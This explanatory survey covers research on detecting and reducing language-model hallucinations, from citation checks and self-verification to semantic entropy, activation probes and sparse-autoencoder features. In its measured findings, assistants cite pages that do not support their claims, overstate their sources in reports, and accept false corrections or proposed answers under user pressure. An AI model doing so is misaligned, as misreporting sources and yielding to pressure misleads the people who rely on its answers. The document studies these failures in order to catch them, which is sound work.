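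These figures may make the citations look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have belonged to all of them. They also judged each linked page separately, so a sentence that needed two pages to support it could be judged unsupported by each.

More searching made the problem worse. The researchers limited two models to different numbers of tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits, and measured how often the cited page supported the sentence:

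| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links stayed relevant throughout, so the models were finding suitable pages but increasingly getting their contents wrong. Some of the percentages may come from very small samples (Claude's at ten calls are consistent with only 39 citations), but the decline is large in both models.

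Amani and colleagues counted all the claims in an answer, including those without a citation. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% were not supported by anything it had retrieved, and these were the least accurate. On a five-point scale for factuality, ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation right after them.

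Citations can also get lost inside a system. Many research assistants consist of several models, one of which takes notes that another turns into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates sentences that the notes do not support from sentences that the notes support but whose citations were dropped. The unsupported sentences are hallucinations. A better search for the source could restore the missing citations.

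Earlier studies found similar weaknesses. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search case law before answering, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers. In 2025, journalists rating four assistants' answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found serious problems with sources in 31% of them. The studies measured different things, so their results can't show whether assistants have improved. In all of them, though, retrieving documents was not enough to prevent unsupported statements. Models also add unsupported material when the document is in the prompt. On an October 2026 summarization test that Hobbs and Hinson cite, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases.

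An answer can pass a check of every citation and still misrepresent its sources as a whole. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing", where a report draws a firmer or broader conclusion than its sources allow. One report concluded that one approach to generating images was more promising than another. It cited a paper in which people preferred images from a system using the first approach, but that system scored lower than its rival on an automatic test, according to a table in the same paper.

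To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted each report's main conclusions and ran two programs over all the documents the report cited. For each conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence and the other searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A language model then rated the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table gives the share of conclusions rated 3 or higher, which the researchers regard as materially misleading, and the range of that share across four sets of questions.

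| System | Conclusions rated 3 or higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The researchers suspect that assistants smooth partly because they don't read their sources fully. This can't be the whole explanation, because Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it was one of the two systems that overstated least. A verifier that looks for one supporting passage per claim would miss most cases of smoothing, because that passage usually exists. To catch them, it also has to search for evidence against the claim.

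## Asking the model to check its own answer

A checker with no documents to consult can still ask the model a second question. The weights have not changed, but the second question may be easier than the first. "When did the Arlen Bridge open?" requires the model to produce a year, while "Did the Arlen Bridge open in 1913?" requires only a yes or a no. Similarly, people can recognize a name on a list even when they could not have recalled it.

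### Recognizing a fact before producing it

A model writes an answer as a series of tokens, and it can go wrong at each one. A yes-or-no answer usually comes down to one choice between two words, so the model may need less exposure to the fact in training to get it right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this idea in *The Future of Facts*. They use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them.

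Nobody can count how often a real fact appears in a large model's training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts on subjects such as politics, medicine and religion. In one of them, a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. They used a small model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3. The training text contained only statements, no questions.

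After each pass through the data, a model had to answer an open question about each fact, accept the right answer when it was proposed, and reject a wrong one. The verification score is the average of the last two results, so guessing earns 50%. Because models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes, the researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They followed the facts through three phases:

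| Phase | Training text | Producing the answer | Recognizing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | sentences about the invented facts | improved later | improved first |
| Further training | about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences | fell sharply | fell slowly, then leveled off |
| Updating | the original sentences with a new answer | switched to the new answer | accepted both the old and the new answer |

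In the first phase, all eight models learned to verify answers before they learned to generate them. At some points a model recognized answers well above chance while producing almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never did in the smallest Phi-4. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

The second phase resembles what happens when a fact appears early in a model's training and never again. Larger models and models trained on the facts for longer kept more of their ability to recognize them. A model may therefore answer an open question incorrectly but still accept the right answer if someone proposes it.

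The updating phase showed a weakness in yes-or-no checks. Suppose a model learns 1931 from the travel sites and later trains on documents that give 1913. If it behaves like the models in the experiment, it will answer 1913 when asked for the year but confirm both dates when asked about each separately. The experiment's training text never said the old answer was wrong, and real documents that report a new fact seldom mention the one it replaces. A checker should therefore also ask about rival answers, and treat confirmation of more than one as a warning.

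These models learned the facts after pretraining, from short, unusually clear sentences. The researchers expect messier text to widen the gap, but they did not test this in pretraining.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training data of leading commercial models, so they chose real facts from 2002 to 2024 that receive different amounts of coverage: daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. They made wrong versions by moving the index by up to 2%, changing the scores by 1 to 10 points, and altering two of the five main lottery numbers.

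GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 went through much the same sequence as the smaller models. For old and little-reported events, they could neither produce nor recognize the answer. With more coverage they could recognize it, and with still more they could do both. They reached the last stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. The table averages results across the three subjects, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

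| Model | Produced the right answer | Accepted the right answer | Rejected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

These averages are weaker evidence of a gap than they seem, because guessing raises scores on yes-or-no questions but hardly at all on open ones. A model that could answer 45% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 72.5% on verification, and GPT 5.4 scored 73%. The same calculation predicts 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 83%. The 28-point gap that the researchers report for GPT 5.4 is not adjusted for guessing.

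Results for particular periods are more convincing. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. It would have averaged 75% by recalling half the scores and guessing on the rest. Part of the difference may come from approximate memory, since a model that recalls only that a game was close can still reject a lopsided score.

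Such a model could help settle a dispute. Suppose two people disagree about a score from that period and one of them is right. If the model judges each claim separately and its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, both about 10% of the time, and neither about 18% of the time.

More reasoning did not help the models produce answers. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of right answers, up from 82%, but also accepted slightly more wrong ones. The models never declined a yes-or-no question, though several often declined to state the lottery numbers. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers because it guessed that statements in prompts like this usually match their source data, not because it remembered the draw.

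The researchers also looked for double confirmation in the Billboard Hot 100 music chart, which changes every week. Models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held the same position the week before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten. This fits the result with invented facts, though a vague memory for dates could also produce it.

A second model's check is not fully independent of the first's. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong share-index value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

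### Asking how likely an answer is to be true

One can ask the model for a probability instead of a plain yes or no. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions and then judge the answers. The judging prompt repeated the question, gave the proposed answer, and offered two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They used the probability that the model gave to "(A)" as its rating of the answer and called it P(True).

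Researchers asked models with up to 52 billion parameters to rate how likely their own answers were to be right on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers in general. However, without examples in the prompt, most ratings were close to 50%, and they were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the answers were right. Adding twenty worked examples mainly improved the calibration and did less to help the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

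Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from people or other models. One reason may be that a model only produces answers it already rates as fairly plausible. Models of every size were best at judging the smaller models' answers.

The ratings improved when the prompt first listed several of the model's own attempts. In one example, the question was who was the third president of the United States. The prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model then had to rate whether "James Monroe" was right. The list helped considerably with short answers, but less with computer programs and worked mathematics problems.

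Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia questions, the largest model's predictions reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on completing passages from stories. Adding a relevant source to the prompt raised the predicted chance of a correct answer, so a high prediction can reflect the prompt as well as what the model learned in training.

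Many commercial systems do not reveal token probabilities, but a user can still ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage, as the prompts in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) do. The two methods can give different results. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's written probabilities were more coherent than those read from its first token.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model's answers should agree across runs when it has learned a fact and differ when it is guessing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to check text without documents or access to the model's probabilities. It takes one main answer, draws 20 more answers to the same prompt, and compares every sentence of the main answer with each of the 20.

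In the most accurate version, a language model checks whether each extra answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average. Suppose the main answer includes "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1932." If three of 20 extra answers support this, 16 do not, and the reply for one is unclear, the score is (16 + 0.5)/20 = 0.825, so the sentence is probably a hallucination.

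The researchers tested the method on 238 passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences against the facts and found errors in 73% of them. The researchers scored the method by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong sentences that the method flags, and the area averages precision over all levels of recall. A method that guesses at random would score about 73%, the share of sentences that contain errors.

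| Method | Finding any sentence with an error | Finding wholly false sentences in passages that are not entirely invented | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Comparison with 20 samples | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Comparison with a Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

The Wikipedia paragraph was clearly better than sampling in the middle column, which is a harder test and closer to what a reader needs, since most answers today are largely right but contain a few errors. The two methods look equally good in the first column, but the starting point of 73% leaves little room for a difference.

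The number of samples mattered less. When ChatGPT was the judge, the method's scores for whole passages had a correlation with human ratings of 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. When GPT-3 judged its own text with four samples, the correlation was 0.73.

A version that needs less compute only counts words, and flags a sentence if one of its words rarely appears in the samples. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends this by combining the counts of words with very similar vectors. That should help with synonyms, but it could merge the counts for 1931 and 1932.

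### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers requires deciding when two of them mean the same thing. "1931", "It opened in 1931" and "The bridge dates from 1931" are three different strings, and a method that compares strings would treat a model that produced all three as uncertain. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method has three steps:

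1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread over them.

For a question x, with c standing for each group in turn, the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer falls in group c. One can estimate it by adding up the likelihoods of the sampled answers in the group and rescaling so the groups sum to 1. If the likelihoods are unavailable, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

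Suppose a model answers the bridge question ten times, and six answers mean 1931, three mean 1913 and one means 1932. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is the natural one. Other sets of ten answers give other values:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| ten different years | 2.30 |
| six of 1931, three of 1913, one of 1932 | 0.90 |
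| ten of 1931 | 0 |
| ten of 1913 | 0 |

Agreement between samples measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. The bridge opened in 1913, but ten answers of 1931 score 0, the same as ten answers of 1913.

Repeated mistakes in the training data make this worse. The counting model from the five Arlen documents has an entropy of 1.21 nats over the four possible years. If 300 travel sites listed 1931 and the archive still listed 1913, the same smoothing rule would raise the probability of 1931 to 301/305 and lower the entropy to about 0.08 nats, making the same wrong answer look almost certain.

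Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to detect only "confabulations", which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They treat consistent errors learned from bad data as a separate problem.

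The main test of semantic entropy used five sets of questions and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with ten samples for each question. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. The wrong answers included consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot be expected to catch, so arbitrary errors must have been common in these models. The models date from 2023, and P(True) did better in the larger ones, so the ranking could be different for 2026 models.

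The method also depends on how answers are grouped. Llama 2 sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" as the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly reported uncertainty.

Longer texts by the same model can also differ without disagreeing. One biography of a person may begin with their family and another with their career. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers therefore split the text into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

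### Separate verification questions

A model can also use new questions to correct its answer. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to test the facts in it, answer those questions, and revise the draft. In their example, the model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and it leaves her off the final list.

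Producing the list means going from a city to its people, while answering the follow-up question means going from a person to a city. Because of the reversal curse, a model may be able to recall the same fact in only one of these directions.

The researchers tested the method on 56 requests of this kind, using Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta. They varied whether the model could see its draft while it answered the verification questions.

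| Method | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Questions answered together, without the draft | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Questions answered one at a time, without the draft | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Hiding the draft helped because models tend to repeat whatever is in their context, including their own mistakes. Most of the improvement came from shortening the lists. The best version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. But on 418 questions that each had several short answers, verification raised the share of the model's answers that were right from 40% to 50%, and the share of the right answers that the model found from 38% to 46%.

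Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, remove the subject's name from a passage and ask the model to name the subject from the remaining description. If ChatGPT describes the Arlen Bridge and then, given only the description, names another bridge, the method flags the passage. They report that this detected false passages better than earlier self-checks and used fewer tokens. The method can also flag accurate passages because of the reversal curse, in which a model that can describe a subject from its name may fail to name it from the description.

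In their test set, passages about less widely covered subjects more often contained errors for such checks to find. They used the number of Google results for a subject as a rough measure of how much training text mentioned it. Of the 100 passages in each group, 14 contained errors when the subject had over a million results, 24 when it had between 100,000 and a million, and 40 when it had fewer than 100,000.

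Some later systems use documents to answer the verification questions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a design in which the model answers each question from retrieved documents, fetches more if its confidence is below a threshold, and flags the claims it cannot verify. Using documents can correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, which asking the model alone would miss, but it brings back the difficulties of finding and judging sources.

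### Training a model to check itself

Extra questions and samples make every answer slower and more expensive. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead trained models to carry out a check as part of answering. Their method, VeriFY, builds training examples from trivia questions as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A stronger model writes a verification question, for example by rewording the original or asking about something that the answer implies.
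3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in view.
5. A judge decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if not, with a refusal to answer.

Many of these examples contain false statements, which the model could learn to repeat. The researchers therefore left these statements in the text but excluded them from the loss, so that the model learns how to respond to mistakes without being trained to make them.

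The table gives average results on 100 trivia questions. "Refusal training" teaches a model to decline the kinds of questions it previously got wrong. With "repeated sampling", the model declines when several of its sampled answers disagree.

| Model | Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 77.0 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | repeated sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 |
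| Gemma 2 9B | VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 67.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | VeriFY | 60.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 79.9 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | repeated sampling | 58.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VeriFY | 75.0 | 10.1 |

For Gemma, VeriFY removed 12.3 wrong answers, with a net loss of 2.7 right ones. It withheld 4.8 answers that the original model had given correctly, but correctly answered about two questions that the original had not. Repeated sampling did almost as well for Gemma, though it needs several answers to every question. For Llama, repeated sampling removed more errors than VeriFY, but it also removed more than 20 right answers.

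Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if the model's first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second did not agree. They discarded every case in which the model repeated a wrong answer. This avoids teaching the model to trust wrong answers, but it also means the model learns little about consistent errors, which are the hardest to detect by questioning.

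The trained models also remained unreliable on harder questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions often combine several facts, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's attempted answers rose only from 44% to 56%. Training on examples from another model family barely worked. Qwen 2.5 7B correctly declined 21.7% of trivia questions after training on its own examples, but only 0.3% after training on Gemma's. Models seem to differ in which facts they are unsure of, so each has to be trained on its own mistakes.

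### How the conversation changes the answer

The same model can pass or fail a check depending on what came earlier in the conversation. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens after a user persuades a model to accept a false correction. They first confirmed that the model could answer a question correctly in two wordings. They then contradicted it up to four times, with growing insistence and finally an appeal to authority, to get it to adopt a particular wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the wrong answer on 96% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Qwen 3.5 9B on 55%.

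From the point where the model gave in, they tried different versions of the earlier conversation. Each version ended with the same question and an instruction to ignore any previous claims. For 46 questions on which Llama 3.2 3B had given in, the results were:

| What remained of the conversation | Right answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| everything, including the false correction | 16 |
| the original question and the model's right answer | 32 |
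| the original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
| nothing | 41 |

The weights were the same in every row, so most of the wrong answers in the first row occurred because the conversation had made the fact harder to retrieve, not because the model had lost it. The corresponding differences for Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant. Starting a new conversation did not generally help a separate group of larger models. After 87 false corrections, they answered correctly 79 times in the original conversation and 75 times in a new one.

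The wording used to persuade the models mattered more than the wording of the final question. When the researchers replaced their original contradiction with twelve others, the three models gave in 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average. Rewording the final question made no significant difference. Llama answered 24 of 47 questions correctly with the original wording and 29 with a new one.

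Repeating every check in a new conversation can filter out false corrections, but it can also filter out genuine ones. Dutta and colleagues tried this with two small models. Whenever a model changed its answer, they asked it the original question and a reworded version in separate conversations, and accepted the result only if both answers agreed. Surviving false corrections fell from 2 in 200 to none. But on another 200 questions, where the user's correction was genuine, the number of right final answers fell from 163 to none, because the new conversations left out the evidence the model needed.

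## Reading the model's activations for signs of error

Questioning a model only produces more text, which earlier parts of the conversation can influence. Anyone with the model's weights can look at its activations instead. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and for every token each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. If wrong answers leave a recognizable pattern in the activations, a small classifier called a probe can learn to detect it. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't do this, because the developers keep the weights private.

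### Building a probe

Researchers usually build a probe in four steps:

1. They collect statements or model outputs and label each one right or wrong.
2. They run the model on each text and record the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer.
3. They fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The model's own weights stay the same.
4. They test the classifier on subjects that were not in its training set.

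The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe adds b to the dot product w · h, and σ turns the total into a probability, p. Suppose h has only two numbers, w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. An answer with h = (2, 1) gives a total of 1.5 and p = 0.82, while one with h = (0.5, 1.5) gives p = 0.22. If the label 1 meant "wrong" in training, the first answer is probably wrong.

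A probe with thousands of weights can also fit coincidences in its training examples. If all the examples were about bridges, it might learn that dates in the 1930s were usually right. The last step uses new subjects for this reason.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran an early test of this kind. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, making most of the false ones by taking a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34." They trained a probe, a small neural network rather than a linear one, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, where guessing would be right half the time.

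| Topic left out of training | Accuracy with OPT 6.7B | Accuracy with Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

The table uses the layer that worked best for each model, which makes the results look slightly better than they are. Still, OPT scored only 54% when the researchers gave it a few examples and asked it directly whether the statements were true. The researchers suspect that the probe did better on cities and companies because the training data contained more about them, but they did not search either training corpus.

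The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT itself had written. Of 245 such sentences, 48.6% were true, but the probe classified about 70% as true. Its accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers raised the cut-off. GPT-4, given only the text of the sentences, reached 84%. A model's own mistakes are usually more plausible than a random atomic number, and Azaria and Mitchell note that the probe may have been classifying any plausible sentence as true.

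The probe did more than measure likelihood, though. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a likelihood about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", which is longer and less common, but the probe gave the first sentence a 0.03 probability of being true and the second 0.62. Unusual wording could still mislead the probe. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" scored 0.99, but "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing, scored 0.05.

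A model can write a false sentence even if its activations contain signs that the sentence is false, because it writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". "Smallest" is a natural next word, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences start that way. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

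### From whole statements to single names

Later researchers simplified the probe and looked for the best place to apply it. According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear structure in the activations for true and false statements, and another group could predict hallucinations before the model began to answer.

Hadas Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that the signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer. If a model answers a question about South Carolina's capital with "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education", the activations are best read at "Columbia" rather than at the end of the sentence. Their probes could sometimes pick the right answer from several samples even when the model rarely gave it. But a probe trained on one kind of task usually worked poorly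 on others, and much of what did transfer could also be obtained from the output probabilities. This is evidence against models having one general signal for truth.

A long answer may contain dozens of names and dates, only a few of them wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token for hallucination as the model writes it. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation in a model's answers. They counted an item as a hallucination if Claude found it unsupported or did not find enough information to decide.

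Often only part of a labeled phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the "02". Training therefore gradually shifts emphasis from the score of every token to the highest score in each phrase, which should be high for an invented item and low for a real one. The test also scores each phrase by its highest-scoring token.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for probes with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the activations to make errors easier to detect. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between sampled answers.

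| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The mathematics result is surprising because the probes were trained only on factual answers. The linear probe's advantage was less consistent for Llama 3.1 8B, where the entropy of the next-token probabilities did slightly better than the probe on trivia and semantic entropy did slightly better on mathematics. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

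Even these results leave a reader with many errors. When the cut-off was set to wrongly flag 10% of supported items, the best probe caught about 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. In an answer with 90 real names and 10 invented ones, it would flag about seven invented names and nine real ones. The researchers also used a probe to make models stop and decline to answer whenever a token scored too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

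The labels also contain errors. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labeling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The system could label a real but obscure person, such as the engineer Edith Marlow, "hallucinated" because its search found nothing about her. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to flag obscure names. The probe is also less suited to catching false claims about real things, such as "Edith Marlow designed the town hall" when someone else designed it, because these claims contain no invented name.

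### A critic inside the model

A probe returns a number, which doesn't explain what is wrong. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, a paper from Samsung Research America, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) instead trained an adapter, called the Latent Critic, to name the error. It checks tool calls, the structured commands that an AI agent sends to other software. If a user writes only "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent books a flight for March 26, the critic should output "ungrounded: date".

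While the agent writes the command, the adapter processes the same tokens. A special token then marks the end of the command, and the critic writes its verdict. In training, only the special token and the verdict count toward the loss, so the adapter doesn't have to learn to write commands.

The researchers compared the critic with an external judge, a model of similar size that they trained on the same examples to give the same verdicts. On commands from the agent Qwen3-4B, the critic had an AUROC of 0.966 and the judge 0.915. Because long commands might be harder to check, they also divided the cases into four equal groups by length. The last row covers only the longest tenth of cases and overlaps with the row above it.

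| Length of the command in characters | Latent Critic | External judge |
|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 0.966 ± 0.018 | 0.894 ± 0.042 |
| 90–127 | 0.965 ± 0.023 | 0.926 ± 0.029 |
| 128–173 | 0.980 ± 0.016 | 0.968 ± 0.019 |
| 174–853 | 0.955 ± 0.025 | 0.903 ± 0.040 |
| 292 or more | 0.865 ± 0.080 | 0.803 ± 0.106 |

The critic scored higher in every group, but the margins of error overlap in all except the shortest. The longest tenth has only 31 cases, too few to establish a difference. Both systems appear to do worse there, which matters because 292 characters is only a few sentences. The critic has a clearer advantage in speed, adding 58 milliseconds per command in one test, compared with 884 for the judge.

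It is less clear that the critic succeeds because it reads the agent's internal states. A linear probe on the unmodified model scored only 0.782, and 0.616 on unfamiliar tools. The same kind of probe on the adapter's activations scored 0.944 and 0.915. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh conclude that the adapter amplifies a signal already present in the model. But the adapter also processes the conversation and the command, as the judge does, so it may have learned to compare them instead. With a Llama-based agent and unfamiliar tools, the critic's advantage over the judge nearly disappeared (0.649 against 0.630).

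The critic checks whether the user supplied a value, not whether the value is true or agrees with the training data, so a date that the agent guesses correctly still counts as a hallucination.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers can also search for what a model's activations represent without first choosing a label. One way is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something recognizable.

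Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models to look for features that separate known names from unknown ones. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then looked for features that were active at the last token of known names but rarely at the last token of unknown names, and for features with the opposite pattern.

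The best features worked across all four types of name. One was active for "Michael Jordan", the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The method also found such features in Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether these features affect what a model does, the researchers changed them while the model was running. If d is a feature's pattern and x is the list of activations, they replaced x with

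x + αd

where α sets the strength of the change. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them. It also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. In one case, the model had declined to answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but with the "known" feature strengthened, it invented an answer.

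These changes were about twice as large as the activations, so they show what effects the features can have but not how large those effects usually are. In an experiment that is more informative about normal use, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could produce the "unknown" pattern, and the model declined far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger models.

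Attention heads, which move information from one token to another, are part of the explanation. Some heads normally carry facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads take less information from the name, even when the model had learned facts about it.

The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions as a chatbot does. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that post-training made use of an existing familiarity signal. They also found another feature, active before the model answered, that distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, this feature was active on statements such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", which suggests that it represents missing information more generally.

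### What a probe responds to

A probe learns whatever property distinguishes its training examples, and several properties may distinguish them equally well. Suppose a probe scores three claims about the Arlen Bridge, which opened in 1913 although most documents give 1931. Suppose also that the people who rate the model's answers have read the travel sites.

| What the probe responds to | "It opened in 1913" | "It opened in 1931" | "It opened in 1932" |
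|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | high | low | low |
| Agreement with most training documents | low | high | low |
| Expected approval from the raters | low | high | low |
| Familiarity of the bridge | high | high | high |
| A plausible date for a bridge | high | high | high |

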